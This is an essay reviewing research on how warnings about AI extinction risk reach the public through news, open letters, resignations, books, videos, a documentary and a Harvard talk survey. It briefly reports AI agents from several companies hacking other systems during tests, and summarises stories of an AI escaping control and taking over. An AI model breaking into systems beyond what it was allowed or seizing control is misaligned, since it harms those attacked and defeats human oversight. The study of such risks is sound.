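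If the media and the public rank issues similarly, that doesn't show which ranking produced the other, since editors also cover what their readers already care about. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes Swedish research that followed opinion over time. Issues that received more coverage in the traditional news media came to seem more important to the public, but the researchers found no such effect for issues that were low on the media's agenda. Other scholars doubt that agenda-setting theory still holds, because people can now choose channels that suit their existing interests.

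If the theory holds for AI, an occasional article about extinction won't make people rank AI higher among the issues they care about, but weeks of heavy coverage should. This might help explain why, in mid-2026, more than a quarter of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. They had heard the claim, but the news was probably about other things on most days.

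Agenda-setting also applies to a topic as a whole. An article about pupils cheating with chatbots may raise the salience of AI as much as an article about loss of control does, so the amount of coverage is hard to interpret without examining its content.

### What news about AI contains

Ryazanov and colleagues measured what may be the sharpest jump in coverage. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, based in the United States, Britain and India. The articles came from the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842. (Their abstract calls this a tenfold rise, but the averages make it a little over sixfold.)

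They then ran software that sorts sentences by the kind of situation they describe. Linguists call such a situation a frame, a different use of the word from the campaigner's. A warning is a frame with a speaker, a topic and a message, and the software would find one in a headline about artists warning people against AI-generated images. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings' share of the frames roughly tripled.

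On those figures, about 50 articles a month mentioned danger before ChatGPT and about 377 did afterwards. If the share of AI articles mentioning danger had stayed at 37.7%, the number would still have risen to about 317. Readers saw more about danger mainly because there were more articles about AI.

Sentences about danger also presented AI as its source more often after the release. Two annotators each read 400 sentences that contained a danger frame, half from before the release and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences, and the other in 31%. For the later sentences, the two figures were 64% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about vague threats from AI also roughly doubled, to around 30%. A reader who sees "the dangers of AI" without any detail may become concerned without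 learning how the danger would arise.

ChatGPT may not account for all of the change. The later six months, which ran to the end of May 2023, also included a widely reported open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Existential risk is a small part of the coverage of AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into types. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm, about half covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7% of them, or less than 3% of all the articles. These shares are rough because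 the model's sorting scored 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when the researchers compared it with their own. They reported only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases it should have.

The same three researchers got a much better match, 0.90, with a simpler set of seven categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied these categories to 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles, 37% of the American ones and 25% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, which includes cyberattacks and disinformation, was most common in Australia and Britain, at about 38%, and least common in the United States, at 31%.

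Within the United States the researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Harm reported | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

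Outlets on both sides wrote a great deal about misuse, but right-leaning outlets reported that governments might make AI "woke", while left-leaning ones reported that AI might spread far-right propaganda. In coverage of AI safety failures, left-leaning articles tended to be about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones about extinction and loss of control. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in those from left-leaning ones (6.8%). The gap is small, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 6% of the American articles. Both studies also omit most paywalled newspaper articles.

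North American news about AI seems more negative than AI news elsewhere, but the reason may have little to do with AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI from twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles about other subjects. Two language models classified each article's tone and identified the moral of its story, such as a call for caution or for innovation. About 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, against 13% to 15% elsewhere, but so were 41% of North American articles about other subjects. Cautionary morals were 15 points more common in North America. Adjusting for tone reduced that gap to 5 points, so most of it is associated with a negative tone that North American outlets use for nearly every subject.

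In smaller countries, a few people can supply most of the argument. Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion articles about AI and found 318, of which 74 were really about the subject. Three of the researchers divided up the 74 and judged that 32 made no argument about risk, 31 were about concrete risks in the near future and 11 were about hypothetical or existential risks. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of those 11, and one mathematician wrote four. No politician, campaigning organisation or academic computer scientist wrote any of them.

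The sample of 74 articles is small, and only one person coded each article, so there is no way to know how often the coders would have agreed. Colleagues coded the two articles that one of the researchers had co-written, including one headlined with the claim that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems.

The newest of these studies covers news only up to autumn 2024. There seems to be no comparable analysis of coverage from 2025 or 2026, when warnings became more frequent and more of them came from inside AI companies.

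### Open letters and public statements

Experts can create a news event themselves by signing a joint statement. Four such statements drew wide coverage between 2023 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, wrote the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for | What followed |
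|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers and technology executives, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading company paused; Musk launched his own AI company that summer |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That the world give extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | About a week later, Britain announced an international summit on AI safety |
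| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio and public figures from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry, then over 100,000 others | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it | Companies carried on; in September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build the means of pacing automated AI development | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; Amodei called for pacing in September |

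The last column gives the order of events, which doesn't establish that one caused another. For instance, Britain's prime minister had already met the heads of three AI companies to discuss safety several days before the May 2023 statement appeared.

The one-sentence statement is 22 words long, so newspapers could print it in full. It also contained no demand of anyone in particular, which made it easy for company heads to sign, much as mild wording had helped the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter. The pause letter included a demand, and within months anyone could see that the companies had ignored it.

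The pause letter was harder to retell accurately. Even Bruinsma and colleagues describe it as a call to pause "the development of large language models", when the letter covered only systems more powerful than the best one then available. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute, which studies the harms of AI, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors wrote that attention belonged on the damage AI was already doing. Their reply gave reporters a dispute to cover, which probably increased the letter's reach while making its message less clear.

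The employees' letter had an advantage as news because its signatories build the systems they were writing about. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, including Amodei. The next day the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave 1,224 and called the letter the most important open letter in years. By 2 August Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Reports that give different numbers may therefore all be right for their date. Nobody knows how many employees read the letter and declined to sign, so we can't calculate what share of its readers signed.

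The signatories wanted Washington to help build the tools to slow AI down, in case that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, kept that condition, but CNN dropped it from its headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The shorter version makes a better headline, but it turns a request for the ability to slow AI down into a request to slow it down.

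Employees had used an open letter to put pressure on their own employers earlier in the year. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes nearly a thousand who urged the two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the military's use of AI. "Pacing the Frontier" caused less conflict between its signatories and their managers, since it was addressed to the government and some of the managers had signed it.

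### The social amplification of risk

In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk, a framework for describing why one warning fades in an afternoon and another spreads around the world, which agenda-setting does little to explain. They treated news of a hazard as a signal that passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal by choosing what to pass on, simplifying it and adding a judgement. A signal grows when there is a lot of information, when experts dispute it in public, when someone dramatises it, and when it calls up images people already have.

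The reaction then has its own consequences, which Kasperson and colleagues compared to ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time but led to stricter rules and higher costs for the whole nuclear industry, because people took it as a sign of what else could go wrong.

AI risk fits this description well because experts disagree about it openly, films have given people images of it, and a minor accident in a test can look like a sign of something far larger. News media can also weaken warnings. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research on Canada, where mainstream media were reluctant to cover controversies about AI while the country promoted itself as a leader in the field.

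Critics objected early on that the word "amplification" suggests the risk has a true size and that the public's reaction overshoots it. This is a particular problem for AI risk, because nobody agrees on its size. The framework can still help trace how a message changed on its way to the public, but it predicts little, because any outcome can be described afterwards as amplification or its opposite.

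### July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI tools had also carried out hacks. Members of the House of Representatives responded that month with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to let Congress shut down AI models that threaten the public. The employees' letter came out on 28 July. When the next warning came, reporters mentioned these incidents alongside it.

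Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and posted his reasons on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on the early stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He saw hope for agreements between American companies on the pace of development, but wrote that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* calls this last claim "the one that traveled".

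Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post had more than 125 million views. Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that saw it, and many of them will have scrolled past. Coxon had left before any of his Anthropic shares became his to keep, which made it harder to dismiss him as someone promoting the company.

Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. By the morning of 9 September, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had combined the two posts into one story. Readers could have taken the resignation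 alone as a private grievance, but a senior colleague's agreement made that much harder.

The story changed as it spread.

- Hubinger wrote "more than 10%". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" from her headline.
- Both men said that today's models pose little or no risk of extinction. Maxwell kept this point, but CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left it out, and so did the later Reuters summary in The Straits Times.
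- The estimate was Hubinger's own. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* took the trouble to explain that it was not Anthropic's official position.
- Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about 2030, and Hubinger's was roughly 2036. Readers who met both in one article could easily take the 10% as a forecast for 2030.

The BBC also covered Hubinger's estimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* ("Blood-curdling AI confession") gave a Turkish translation of Coxon's thread by the next day. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* gave a Croatian version, which it credited to another Croatian outlet. Both reproduced most of the thread, including the hopeful part about agreements between companies, so a small outlet that copies a warning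 may preserve more of it than a large one that summarises it.

In later interviews, Coxon gave a shorter timeline. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and he told *WIRED* that his colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". He also told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction.

Officials reacted partly because reporters asked them to. CBS News asked Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about Coxon's claims. A government spokesperson answered that the institute was working closely with the companies and had tested OpenAI's newest model the week before. The spokesperson did not say whether Coxon was right, but the question had drawn a British government response to a resignation in San Francisco.

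On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the pace needed managing, and Musk posted "Dario is right". In July, reporters had attributed the call for restraint to the companies' employees. Now they could attribute it to the companies' leaders, which made a more surprising story, whatever readers thought of the leaders' motives.

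By the end of the month, the public's reaction was also news. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), published by CNN, reports that Molly Kinder had just dropped her children at school in Washington when she read insiders' warnings of extinction on her phone. Kinder runs an organisation concerned with AI and jobs and knew the field well. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. The warnings had reached her through social media, and her alarm then reached other parents through CNN, a ripple of the kind that Kasperson and colleagues described.

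### What the 69% shows

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on September 20, while these events were still recent, asked American adults whether they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. According to The Straits Times, 69% said they had.

That would be a very large audience for a story about technology policy, but people often describe their own habits inaccurately. In 2009 the political scientist Markus Prior compared what Americans told pollsters with measurements of television audiences, and found that surveys overstated the audience for network news about threefold on average. A question that describes the story makes it even easier to say yes. "Followed" also covers everyone from people who read Amodei's essay to people who only glimpsed a headline, so the 69% measures exposure, not comprehension.

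In the same poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing. These totals do not show whether the news persuaded anyone, or even whether people who had followed it were more likely to want a slowdown. Among those who had followed the news, support for a slowdown could be anywhere from 35%, if everyone who had missed the news supported it, to 80%, if nobody who had missed it did.

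A breakdown by audience would narrow that range but would not establish the cause, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The Straits Times also did not give an earlier result for the slowdown question, so opinion may have been the same in June.

The Existential Risk Observatory measured its latest rise in American awareness in August, before Coxon or Hubinger had posted. July's disclosures and the employees' letter could have contributed to that rise, but Coxon's and Hubinger's posts can't have.

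Surveying the same people before and after a burst of news would come closer to an answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had surveyed one group of Americans twice by July 2026, before most of this happened. Asking them the same questions a third time would show whose opinions changed, and whether the opinions of people who followed the warnings changed more than those of people who held similar views in July but missed the warnings.

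## Books, video, film and public talks

A news report can state in one sentence that a scientist at Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Explaining his reasons takes much longer, because the argument has several steps and most people will object to at least one. For example, a reader who wonders why nobody would simply switch the system off needs an answer before the rest of the argument makes sense. Books, long videos and public talks allow time to answer such objections.

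Long formats also take more of the audience's time. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 takes about ten seconds to read, while a book of 60,000 words takes about four hours. Few people spend an evening on a subject that doesn't already interest them, so long formats usually reach fewer people than headlines do, and those people were more interested to begin with. Because the audience is self-selected, it is hard to tell how much a book or film has changed anyone's mind.

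### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares is its president. Most of their earlier writing was for specialists. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described the new book as concise and aimed at a broad audience.

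According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the first of the book's three parts sets out the basic case that AI is dangerous, the second tells a story in which one AI system escapes and takes over, and the third argues for an international halt. A commenter on Soares's announcement says MIRI staff reported that the book helped them fit the whole argument together. The staff had every reason to praise it, but if people who work on this for a living found that useful, a newspaper reader who has seen only pieces of the argument has probably never put them together.

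Little, Brown published the book on 16 September 2025. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that it reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. The rankings don't include sales figures, but the book had about 5,000 advance orders shortly before publication. Even if 100,000 Americans bought it, that would be about one adult in 2,700.

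Far more people must have come across the book than read it. MIRI listed a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, an extract in *The Atlantic*, and interviews with the *Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and Steve Bannon's *War Room*. The *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* named the book among the best of 2025, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. Because the title states the book's conclusion, every article repeated that conclusion, but people who saw only the title did not learn the reasons for it.

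People who share the authors' worry disagreed about whether the book should have been so blunt. According to Astral Codex Ten, one side thinks moderate language keeps people in universities, companies and governments willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might respond to a plain statement of the case. The book's sales don't show which side is right, because nobody published a milder version for comparison.

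### "AI 2027" and the video channels

"AI 2027", which a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published online in April 2025, presents the argument as a story. It follows, month by month, an AI company that uses its systems to automate its own research until they are far more capable than the people who built them. The story then splits into two endings, and humanity dies out in one of them. Readers can see how each event leads to the next, which a probability alone would not show them. In May 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

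Many people met the scenario through interviews and videos that retold it. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Michaël Trazzi (2025) describes how he learned it. He first listened to a podcast interview with two of its authors, then read the full text while playing the audio version, watched two video adaptations, and edited clips from Kokotajlo's interviews. He understood more each time but still felt he was missing much of the research behind it. Trazzi makes videos about AI risk, so he had more reason to persist than most viewers.

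Both adaptations came from YouTube channels that specialise in AI. The table lists the costs included in a September 2025 estimate for four such channels, with a measure of each one's audience at about that time.

| Channel | What it makes | Cost counted | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | Explanations of technical arguments | $1 million over ten years | 46 million minutes watched on his own channel |
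| Rational Animations | Animated films | $4.4 million | 1.4 million views for one video made with the campaign group ControlAI |
| AI Species | Dramatised scenarios, including "AI 2027" | $200,000 | About 7 million views |
| AI in Context | A film of "AI 2027", from the careers charity 80,000 Hours | $126,000 | About 4.5 million views |

Adding these channels' audiences together may count the same people more than once. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch one of the channels tend to subscribe to all of them. Many viewers also leave early. Trazzi's most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views, but only 15.5% of viewers watched it to the end.

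### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* had advantages that YouTube channels lack. Its co-director Daniel Roher had won an Oscar, Focus Features put the film in cinemas across the United States, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to appear. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks them what kind of world his child will live in. WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026) reports that the filmmakers interviewed more than 40 people and took almost three years. One producer said the film was out of date "literally the minute we started making it". Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in it, hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* had done for climate change.

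*The AI Doc* opened on 27 March 2026 in 786 cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend, according to The Numbers (2026). Takings fell by 61% the next weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825. At about $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw it in those two weeks, and the average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend. Another documentary took $15 million in its first weekend in October 2026, 23 times as much, but that was the best opening for a documentary in 13 years (Fuster, 2026, *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years*).

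Ticket sales also leave out everyone who watched the film at home after its home release on 14 April. People who buy a ticket usually stay to the end. If 106,000 people watched all 104 minutes, their viewing time totaled about 11 million minutes, more than many online videos get from several times as many views.

Critics mostly liked the film. Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews, counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive by October 2026. Critics disagreed about whether the film explained much. LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*, a Greek report on the release, relays the *New York Times* verdict that the film is often interesting but confuses more than it clarifies. Screen Anarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) found the balance between optimists and pessimists frustrating on the surface, but also a fair reflection of how uncertain everyone is.

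In Metro Weekly's review, *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the critic thought the pessimists sounded more realistic, partly because of how much money companies make from AI, and took most of the disaster scenarios to involve companies putting profit before safety. That worry is reasonable, but a company could put safety first and still build a system with the wrong goals. So at least one attentive viewer left more worried for a reason other than the main argument about loss of control.

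The film also reached people through articles about it. The National Interest's *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (2026), which a Washington think tank also posted on its website, recommended the film to readers and argued that Congress must not stay passive. A few of those readers may matter more to a campaigner than a full cinema, and the best-known attempt to measure the value of AI safety videos takes this into account.

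### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a single unit for comparing videos. Austin Chen works at Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects, and Marcus Abramovitch helps to choose which of them get money. AI safety videos are among Manifund's most popular projects, and the two men wanted to know which gave donors the best value. Their unit is

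quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The other three are judgements.

- *Qa* is the quality of the audience, or how much the average viewer matters to the evaluator's aims. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and most audiences score between 1 and 10. Abramovitch suggests that an audience consisting only of the US president might score as much as a billion.
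- *Qf* is fidelity, which combines how important the message is with how well the video gets it across. An average Robert Miles video scores 1. If three minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles, it scores ⅓.
- *Qm* is the alignment of the message with the one the evaluator most wants to spread. It runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

The value for money is the result divided by the cost. The cost includes a fair wage for anyone who worked unpaid, and Abramovitch subtracts whatever the channel earns from advertising and sponsors.

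Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film *Writing Doom*, released in 2024, won a $20,000 prize and had 507,000 views by late 2025. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total viewing time was about 4.6 million minutes (507,000 × 27 × ⅓). That is 228 minutes per dollar of prize money, before any adjustment for quality.

Two of those inputs are guesses. Abramovitch assumed that people watch a third of a video wherever he had no better figure, but Trazzi replied that viewers watched about 40% of one of his own good 12-minute videos and only 12% of his most popular podcasts. *Writing Doom* would score 274 minutes per dollar at 40% and 82 at 12%. The $20,000 is the amount the film won, and its actual cost may be different. Trazzi believes Shepherd spent less than that, possibly under $10,000, which would more than double the score, but counting a proper wage for her time would lower it.

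Abramovitch estimates that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing through YouTube or Super Bowl advertisements, and 10 minutes through paying people the world's average income to watch. He puts good AI safety channels at 150 to 300 minutes per dollar. Only the channels' figure includes the quality factors, however, so some of their lead comes from his own judgements.

Those judgements can reverse a ranking, as with his figures for Miles and for Trazzi's TikTok clips. The clips' viewing time is a corrected figure that Trazzi supplied later.

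| Videos and whose judgement | Minutes per dollar | *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm* | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles, as Abramovitch judged him | 32 | 12 | 380 |
| Trazzi's clips, as Abramovitch judged them | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Trazzi's clips, as Trazzi judged them | 160 | 1.0 | 160 |

On viewing time alone, the clips were five times better value than Miles's videos. Abramovitch's quality factors put Miles ahead by about 24 to 1. They also left the clips with a worse score than a Super Bowl advertisement, which he scored at 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. Trazzi thought his viewers were older and richer, and his clips clearer, than Abramovitch had assumed. His own factors placed the clips among the good channels.

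Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, and a few said they worked in AI safety partly because of him. He had asked about 50 people, most of them at social gatherings in San Francisco. Their answers are good evidence that Miles influenced that circle, but they can't show that his average viewer is worth three times as much as a Rational Animations viewer, the ratio Abramovitch used.

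Mistakes in the data mattered just as much. Abramovitch's first figure for the TikTok clips was 18 minutes per dollar, about a ninth of the corrected one. He also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but Trazzi pointed out that this was the total for the institute's whole channel and that the podcast had about 1 million. Miles replied that he had received about $300,000 in grants, not the $1 million Abramovitch had counted in costs, and that the estimate left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He reckoned the estimate understated his value for money more than twelvefold. Abramovitch had deliberately included the value of Miles's own time, so they disagreed partly about what counts as a cost. Abramovitch called the exercise a first attempt and did not want it to cause large shifts in funding.

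The alignment factor limits what the unit can measure, even with accurate data. Someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown could give *Writing Doom* a *Qm* of −1, and with the other two factors at 1, the video would score −228 minutes per dollar. The unit therefore measures how useful a video is to a particular campaigner, not how much the public has learned.

### Minutes, understanding and action

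YouTube shows creators how long people watched but cannot measure what they understood. Only *Qf* accounts for comprehension in the formula, and the evaluator sets it by watching the video himself. Testing a sample of viewers would be slower, but it would measure comprehension instead of relying on the evaluator's guess.

Trazzi's main objection is that donors who want people to act should count what viewers do. On 30 May 2025, a small channel called Siliconversations released a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives with a tool from ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Trazzi understands from both organisations that ControlAI's video with Rational Animations produced many fewer emails from 1.4 million views. If it produced fewer than 2,000, its rate was below 0.15%.

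He thinks the smaller video did better because it was entirely about sending the email. Sending it was also very easy, and the title promised a "17-Second Trick". A person can send a ready-made email without being able to explain any of the argument behind it, so judging videos by the number of emails sent would favor those that teach very little.

Abramovitch agreed that donors are really paying for thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments. He defended viewing time as an imperfect sign of engagement, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video lasting less than a minute. In his experience, people often need one to three years of contact with these ideas before making a big career change. Trazzi accepted much of this. He admitted that counting immediate actions may be short-sighted, and suggested comparing introductions with other introductions and technical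 interviews with other technical interviews, since a viewer may need both. Trazzi also had a stake in the argument, because Abramovitch had ranked his work low.

They also disagree about how much each extra minute of viewing matters. Trazzi quotes another critic, Michael Dickens, who suspects that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thinks the decline is slight enough to ignore. Suppose that 100 million people watch a two-minute video and 4 million watch an hour-long one. The long video has more total viewing time, at 240 million minutes to 200 million. If the value to each viewer instead grows with the logarithm of the time, say as ln(1 + minutes), the short video is worth 100 million × 1.1 and the long one 4 million × 4.1, so the short video is worth nearly seven times as much. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth. The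 logarithm suits a campaign that wants people to have heard of the risk, but it may be badly wrong for comprehension, since someone who stops after two minutes may have heard only the first step of the argument.

### A book talk at Harvard

Surveying an audience before and after an event shows more directly what a long format does. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience when Soares spoke about his book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

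About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys with answers the researchers could match. The main question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the researchers report as a rise from 50% to 70%.

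That makes the change look larger than it was. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so the median could only move in steps of 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

How far people moved depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject.

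| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The groups had given similar answers before the talk, so starting near the top of the scale does not by itself explain why most experts' answers stayed the same. An obvious explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but only two of the ten changed their answer, which is too few to support a conclusion. People also classified themselves as experts. The survey asked about familiarity only after the talk, when someone whose view had just shifted might well have rated their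 earlier knowledge lower than they would have before the talk.

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall rise. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up. The researchers calculate that this result is about 3,700 times more probable if the true chance of moving up was 29 in 35 than if people were equally likely to move up or down. This likelihood ratio is (29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵.

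The study had no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, so even a shift this large doesn't show why people changed their answers. Some may have given a higher answer because they had spent an hour thinking about the question, or because the speaker plainly hoped they would. Answering anonymously reduces the pressure to please the speaker but doesn't remove it. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin ran the discussion, so an independent repeat would be more useful than usual.

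The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and half of them already put the risk in the 40–60% range or higher. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, though the researchers, unlike the audience, were not told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the matched audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

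Forty people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a response in the second. Some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of the forty changed their minds, the share of people who moved up falls from 33% to 22%.

Neither survey asked people to explain the argument, so the results don't distinguish those who understood Soares from those who trusted him. People became more confident in their estimates, and newcomers' confidence rose most, but listening to a fluent speaker for an hour can make people feel they understand something even when they don't.

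The audience took the second survey immediately after the talk, while the arguments were fresh and before hearing anyone else's reply to them. Persuasion often fades, and a follow-up a month later would have shown how much of this persuasion lasted. The researchers cannot contact the same 89 people again because they collected no names or addresses.

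## Which messages change minds

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of the Harvard talk but had no control group. The organisers could have created one by allocating seats by lottery and also surveying the people who missed out. Random selection makes two large groups alike on average, even in traits nobody thought to measure, such as anxiety. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the talk caused the difference.

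Since 2024, several experiments on messages about AI have used random assignment. The more careful ones were also preregistered, so the researchers published their hypotheses before collecting data and could not select favorable results afterwards. Even in these experiments, many participants are paid volunteers, who may react to a message differently from the rest of the public.

### The distraction objection

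In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk in public, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics who take this view argue that attention is limited, so the more people hear about extinction, the less they will worry about biased decisions, fake images and lost jobs.

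*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the objection that talk about extinction distracts from present harms. For each alleged effect of the talk, critics have to show that the talk caused it and that it draws attention away from those harms. They blame the talk for hype and investment in AI, for example, but the release of ChatGPT explains both more simply. The paper accepts that a message could distract people if it were very abstract, dealt only with future systems and openly played down present harms.

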